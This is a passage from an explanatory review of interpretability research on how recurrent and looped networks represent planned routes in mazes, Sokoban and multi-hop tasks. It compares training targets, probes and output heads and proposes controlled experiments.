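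Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Whether the term fits depends on how much a process must compare options to count as a search.

The agent may also use the path channels to estimate future reward. The researchers think it probably counts the active squares, since each one stands for a step that will lose the agent points.

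### What remains unexplained

The account covers only part of the network. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter in some difficult levels. The researchers don't know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square can change which plan it chooses. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares, and the known kernels don't explain this.

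The kernels are less regular than the description suggests. The clean patterns appear when the researchers average many kernels of the same type. Among the individual kernels plotted for the box-down direction, many show the expected pattern but most do not. The averages may describe the combined effect correctly, but each kernel's function is less certain.

Four more DRC(3,3) agents, trained from different random starting weights, also developed short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. In the main agent, that competition appeared only after about 19 million moves of training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

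The architecture favours a plan stored as a map. A DRC has no separate place for a list of moves that grows with the route, so the natural way to store the route is to spread it over the board. A network with a differently shaped hidden state might store a plan in another form, or store no plan at all. The architecture affects the form of the route more than whether there is one, since the same grid could have held only a field of directions towards the targets.

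There is still little evidence from other designs. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents with ConvLSTM layers that run only once per move. They applied Bush and colleagues' agent-direction probes to two of these agents, setting both probes to about 93% precision. At first, more of the future path could be decoded from the four-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves and played almost equally well. So an agent can carry a partly built route from move to move without the DRC's repeated ticks. However, these agents have grid-shaped memories like the DRC's, and probes can't show whether they use the same kernels.

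Reading weights directly may be much harder in other networks. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), ordinary dense models have weights that are hard to interpret because of superposition, where a network stores many features in overlapping sets of numbers. The DRC is unusually easy to read. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on it, the usual tool for separating overlapping features, and the resulting features scored an average of 5.9 F1 points lower than single channels at matching the agent's moves.

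## Experiments that change what the network is trained to output

Weight analysis showed how one agent builds and uses a route, but it can't show whether the same network would have built one with a different training target. Testing this requires training one network on several targets and comparing the hidden states. A few studies come close to doing this.

### One design with two kinds of output

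In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo designed a recurrent network that can output either a path map or a single move. Its core is a convolutional LSTM, like the layers of the DRC, and receives the maze image at every iteration. Three more convolutional layers turn the hidden state into scores. For a path map, each pixel gets two scores, as in DT-Net. For a move, each pixel gets four, one per direction, and a pooling step keeps each direction's highest score across the image.

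Both versions learn from labelled mazes, so comparing them avoids one difference between HRM and the Sokoban agent, which learned from rewards. The move version also treats each maze as a separate example and carries nothing over to the next move. If a route appears in its hidden state, the network can't be storing it for a later move.

The table gives accuracy on mazes much larger than those in training, averaged over ten training runs. For comparison, Esteves and colleagues trained DT-Net, with the same pooling step added for moves, and a network without recurrence.

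| | Path map, standard mazes | Path map, thin mazes | Single move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (pixels) | 24×24 | 11×11 | 7×7 to 15×15, small ones first |
| Test images (pixels) | 124×124 | 61×61 | 129×129 |
| NeuralSolver's channels | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| NeuralSolver's parameters | 53,000 | 53,000 | 231,000 |
| NeuralSolver's accuracy | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| DT-Net's accuracy | 91.1% | 42.8% | 74.1% |
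| Accuracy without recurrence | 0% | 0% | 72.5% |

NeuralSolver does almost perfectly in both formats, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The network without recurrence never gets a whole map right, yet it picks the correct move in 72.5% of mazes. An agent in a corridor has only two ways to go, and one of them often leads to a nearby dead end, so a high score for moves requires much less information about the route than a high score for maps.

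### Where the hidden state is still changing

To see how the move version works, Esteves and colleagues compared each pixel's hidden state after every iteration with its state after the last one, treating the pixel as settled once the two matched. In a 35×35 maze, the dead ends settled first, and at iteration 90 only the optimal path from the agent to the goal was still changing. The predicted move became correct once the state near the agent had settled too.

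This looks like dead-end filling, even though the network wasn't trained to output a path. But in a larger maze of 61×61 pixels, the network settled on the right move without finding the whole path. Esteves and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need to find the path to predict the next move.

A network trained to output only the next move can reach its answer before it has worked out the whole path. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with a dead end five squares to its left and the goal 200 squares to its right. Once a signal from the dead end has reached the agent, the network can rule out going left and answer "right", even if most of the long corridor is still unsettled. A network trained to output the whole path would have to keep working until it had labelled all 200 squares.

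In an open room, the same design with the same four outputs shows no route. The labels are vertical moves until the agent is level with the goal, then horizontal moves. The images suggest that the network starts with "up" as its default output while a signal spreads upward from the goal, and that the output changes to "down" if the signal reaches the agent, because the agent must then be above the goal. So whether anything like a route appears depends on the task as well as the output format.

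The images show where the state changes but not what it encodes. A region that settles last might hold labels for "on the route", directions towards the goal, or only traces of a signal passing through. A probe for path membership could help separate these cases, but the study doesn't include one. It also shows these images only for networks that output a single answer, not for the path-map version.

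### Why this is not a clean comparison

The two versions of NeuralSolver also differ in several ways besides their output.

The move version trains on mazes with one-pixel walls and a randomly placed agent, whereas the standard path-map mazes have two-pixel corridors and a start at a dead end. Such details can affect accuracy even when the output format stays the same. The thin mazes in the table come from the same 9×9 and 59×59 sets as the standard ones, but redrawing them with thinner corridors and borders cut DT-Net's accuracy from 91.1% to 42.8%.

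The two versions also differ in how many training labels they get from each maze. A 24×24 path map supplies 576, while a move supplies one. Esteves and colleagues compensated for this with a curriculum that started with small mazes and added larger ones every few epochs. Without it, accuracy on moves fell to 95.3%. They also gave the move version 64 channels, twice as many as the path-map version, and accuracy fell to 78.8% when they reduced these to 32. A target with more labels may therefore make it easier to learn a procedure that works on mazes of any size, which would affect the hidden state even if neither task strictly required a route.

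The pooling step may shape the hidden state. If the agent's pixel scores 3 for "down" and a distant pixel scores 4 for "left", the network outputs "left". Training therefore discourages strong arrows on distant squares, at least in a form that the last layers would turn into a move. A head that uses only the agent's position wouldn't have this effect.

### Changing only which answers the loss scores

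Zhou and colleagues' state-machine experiment is a cleaner comparison, though it doesn't use mazes. All its networks have the same kind of output head, which can read an answer at any position in the sequence, and they differ only in which positions count toward the loss.

With ℓₖ for the error in the answer at position k, the loss for one example is

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\ell_k$$

where S is the set of scored positions. Zhou and colleagues compared three choices of S:

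- **Final only:** the last position.
- **All positions:** every position from first to last.
- **One random position:** a single position, drawn anew for each example.

Suppose an example has three symbols, with errors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The final-only loss is 0.9 and the all-positions loss is 0.6. The random version gives 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 with equal probability, so it also averages 0.6. On average, it trains the network on the same objective as the all-positions loss, but it uses only one label per example, like the final-only loss. The random version therefore changes only which positions are covered, whereas switching from a single move to a path map changes both the coverage and the number of labels.

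The table gives results for three training runs per condition on sequences of 32 symbols. An example counts as complete only if the head reads all 32 answers correctly at the same loop. The last row is a further control. Its loss still covers only the final position, but it is computed twice, once eight loops after the end of the sequence and once at a random loop up to that point.

| What the loss scores | Last answer correct at loop 32 | Complete at loop 32 | Complete at loop 64 |
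|---|---|---|---|
| Final position only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All positions | 100% | 100% | 74.3% |
| One random position | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Final position, at varying loops | 100% | 74.1% | 29.6% |

The final-only networks still compute every step in turn, so the training target mainly affected whether the answers were still readable at the end.

The architecture and training together explain why even these networks compute the steps in order. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the first five positions of a long sequence involve exactly the same computation as a sequence of five symbols. The training data included sequences of every length up to 32, and the loss scored the last answer of each. Training therefore encouraged the intermediate answers, since a network had to get position 5 right at loop 5, but it did not require that answer to be readable at loop 32.

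The networks in the last row of the table had to keep an answer readable for at most eight extra loops, yet on average 74.1% of examples were complete at loop 32, when the first answer was 31 loops old. The three runs varied widely, at 99%, 38% and 84%. Information can therefore stay readable for much longer than the loss requires, and how much of it does so can depend on the random seed.

### What the network's own head can miss

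The 0% in the table doesn't prove that the earlier answers have disappeared. Requiring all 32 to be right is very strict. If each were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only

$$0.9^{32} \approx 3.4\%$$

of examples would be complete. In a related test on the final-only networks, the head still agreed with the correct answers at 38% of positions from 9 to 32.

The result also depends on reading the state with the network's own head, which final-only training never trained to read position 5 at loop 32. The head could therefore fail on an answer that the state still contains in another form, and a separately trained probe might find that answer. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues state that the result doesn't show that the information was erased.

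Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) also found this gap between head and probe in *Inside the Loop*. They gave looped transformers a cycle of 16 nodes as a shuffled list of links and asked which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. If the links run 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, the answer for four hops from node 3 is 9, and the intermediate nodes are 11, 6 and 2. In one network they examined closely, the output head gave a node a probability of at most 10% as soon as the walk had passed it, but linear probes could still decode the node for about two more iterations.

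Comparing output formats fairly in mazes requires using the same separately trained probe on every network, because the networks' output heads have learned to extract different information.

### Steps that appear without being requested

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether looped transformers follow the links one by one. They compared a looped network, which applies a block of four layers eight times, with an ordinary network of 32 different layers. The loss applied only to the last layer's output, and no example required the network to output the intermediate nodes of that example's walk. They counted a node as decodable if a linear probe beat a control probe with shuffled labels by at least 50 percentage points.

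The table shows the first layer at which each node became decodable on four-hop questions, for one training run of each kind.

| Network | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 100% |
| Ordinary, same learning rate | 27 | never | never | never | 7% |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
| Ordinary, with an added loss | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 100% |

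In the looped network, the nodes appear one after another, although the loss depends only on the answer. The network also uses these nodes. When Sesodia and colleagues replaced its state with the state from a question with the same links but a different starting node, the network finished the other walk and gave that walk's answer. In two of three runs, this worked every time when they made the swap after the second iteration or later. In the third run, it worked every time only when they made the swap after the sixth iteration or later.

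The ordinary network can solve the task at a lower learning rate, but its intermediate nodes become decodable only in the last few layers. When an added loss also scored the network's output at layers 8, 16 and 24, the nodes became decodable much earlier and more gradually. The target at those layers was the final answer, not the intermediate nodes. A target can therefore change which steps a probe finds even if it doesn't include them. DT-Net's progressive loss similarly uses the finished map as the target at varying iterations.

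This part of the evidence is weak. Only two of five runs with the added loss solved the task, and no run without it did at that learning rate. A network that can't do the task can't be expected to compute the steps, so the fair comparison is with the successful network in the third row, but that network also had a different learning rate.

As in the state-machine experiment, the network was also trained to output the intermediate nodes as answers to other questions. The questions covered every number of hops from 1 to 15, so the node after two hops was the correct answer to some other question. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that the steps would appear without such training. A Sokoban agent's training is similar, because the agent eventually has to output each later step of its route as a move.

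### Correct answers without readable steps

One looped network in the same study, with a two-layer block applied 16 times, got 99% of eight-hop questions right although hops 2 to 7 never became decodable. In another run that differed only in its random seed, those hops were clearly decodable. The first network may have represented them in a form that linear probes miss, or it may have found the answer in another way.

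Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, offer an explanation for some cases of this kind. They trained looped transformers on the final answer alone in three tasks and used the output head to look for the intermediate results. When the task was to follow links between entities, one of their two designs had almost every intermediate entity readable, even in problems longer than any in training. In an arithmetic task, what they found depended on the numbers. Each step there multiplies the current value s by a given number x, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M:

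$$s \leftarrow (s\,x + 1) \bmod M$$

In one test with M = 11, at least 95% of the intermediate values were readable from the third loop onward. With M = 50, the network also got the final answers right on longer problems, but most of the early values were only weakly readable.

In some tasks, a step can make the exact earlier value irrelevant. Take M = 6 and x = 2. A value of 1 becomes 3, and a value of 4 becomes 9, which also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. Later steps give the same result either way, so the network doesn't have to keep track of whether the value was 1 or 4. When M is a prime number such as 11 and x isn't a multiple of it, different values always stay different, so the network can't discard the distinction. Liang and colleagues call tasks compressible if they have steps that merge values in this way. They add that compressibility allows such shortcuts but doesn't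 guarantee them, and that some networks keep nearly all the steps anyway.

The same reasoning applies to output formats in mazes, although Liang and colleagues do not discuss them. Suppose two mazes are identical up to a distant junction, and the goal lies to the left of it in one maze and to the right in the other. The next move is the same in both, so a network that outputs only one move can treat the mazes alike. A network that outputs a map of the path has to distinguish them because their maps differ. Training a network to output a single move therefore lets it compress nearly all the information about the later route.

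Their second design also shows that a step can remain readable after it has stopped being useful. For one intermediate entity, the head still read the right answer in 96.9% of cases after further loops, but the network's score for the correct next entity had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a single direction to the hidden state raised that score to 0.70. In the freezing test on DT-Net, labels instead became readable before the rest of the network could rely on a frozen state. Comparing output formats therefore requires interventions as well as probes.

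### The missing maze experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained the same network on the same mazes to produce different outputs and then probed each version for the route.

In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) replaced HRM's output head with one that estimates the value of each of four possible moves, and trained the network from scratch by reinforcement learning. It learned to navigate small mazes in which doors open and close at random, and reached the goal in about 99% of episodes. Dang and Rawlinson suspected that the hidden state contains part or all of the planned path.

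To test this, they measured how far the hidden state moved while the network computed each move. The hidden state moved less when the network started from its previous state than from a random vector, and it moved more if a door had just opened or closed. They take this as evidence that the agent stores a path and updates it, but they did not train a probe for the path. A map of distances from the goal would also change when a door closes, and so would a mere record of which doors were open.

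Comparing this agent with the HRM that Rodrigues and Kang probed wouldn't isolate the output format either. The HRM is about 50 times as large as the agent, which has 540,000 parameters, and it learned from worked solutions to unchanging mazes. The agent learned from rewards in changing mazes of only 121 squares. The agent would still be worth probing, because its training passes no gradients from one move back to earlier ones. A long route in its hidden state would therefore more likely be a by-product of choosing the current move than preparation for later ones.

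A clean experiment could use NeuralSolver or DT-Net and borrow the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeping the path-map head and changing only which pixels the loss scores. In a maze without loops, exactly one neighbour of the agent's square is on the route. Labelling these neighbours is therefore equivalent to choosing the next move, and no pooling is necessary. Four versions would separate the main factors:

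| Version | What the loss scores | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full map | Every corridor pixel | The usual path-output task |
| Sampled map | One random corridor pixel per maze | The same coverage with a single label |
| Next square | One random open neighbour of the agent per maze | The content of a single move, with the same head and number of labels |
| Pooled move | The move itself | The effect of a different head |

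The comparison between the sampled map and the next square matters most, because those two versions differ only in where the scored pixel lies. All four versions would need the same mazes, agent positions, order of training and number of iterations. They should also be about equally good at choosing the next move when researchers compare them, because a network that hasn't learned the task can't be used to learn what the task requires. If results vary as much between seeds as those above, each version would need perhaps ten training runs.

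The probes should be identical too. A linear probe that receives a single pixel's numbers could predict whether that pixel is on the route, with baselines on the raw image, an untrained network and shuffled labels. Only pixels well away from the agent would count, since the next move already reveals the squares beside it. The researchers would also need to probe every iteration, because a route could appear and fade before the end. The main possible results would have different meanings:

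| Distant route in the next-square version | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Never decodable, though clear in the sampled-map version | The output format accounts for the decoded route |
| Decodable midway, then gone | The network computes the route, and the format determines whether it keeps it |
| As clear as in the sampled-map version | The network's method produces the route whatever the format |

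The third result would still not show that the network plans, because dead-end filling would also produce it. Swapping hidden states between copies of a maze that differ only in their goals would show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes.

In networks that output a list of moves, one could also vary how many moves the loss scores. Regan and colleagues restrict their loss to the correct beginning of a route and the next 25 moves. An experiment could instead score a fixed number of moves, such as 1, 5, 25 or all 100, and measure how far ahead a probe can read in each case. If the readable distance grew in step with the scored distance, the target would be the likely cause. If a probe could read 50 moves in a network trained on five, something else would have to explain the other 45.

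### Mazes with tied routes

Mazes with two equally short routes would separate the correct route from the network's own choice, but the labels have to be chosen carefully. Maze-Hard's labels follow a fixed tie-breaking rule. A solver in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) that breaks ties with a fixed order of directions reproduces the stored path in all 1,000 test mazes, compared with 74.5% to 86.7% for the trained reasoning models cited there. To output these paths, a network has to learn the tie-breaking rule as well as how to solve mazes.

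An experiment could use a maze where the agent stands at one end of a corridor that leads to a ring, with the goal on the far side and both arms of the ring equally long. The next move is the same whichever arm the agent will take. A path-map network has to mark one particular arm, so its training target requires one bit of information about the arms that a next-square target doesn't. The path-map labels would have to follow a fixed rule for choosing the arm, because with random labels the best possible map would give each arm a probability of 50%.

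A probe could then compare the two arms in the hidden state of the next-square network. If both arms look alike, the network may have computed which squares lie on some shortest route without selecting an arm. If one arm stands out, the training target can't have required the network to select it. Researchers could let the network continue move by move to see whether the agent takes that arm, and then edit the hidden state as the agent reaches the ring to see whether it takes the other arm.
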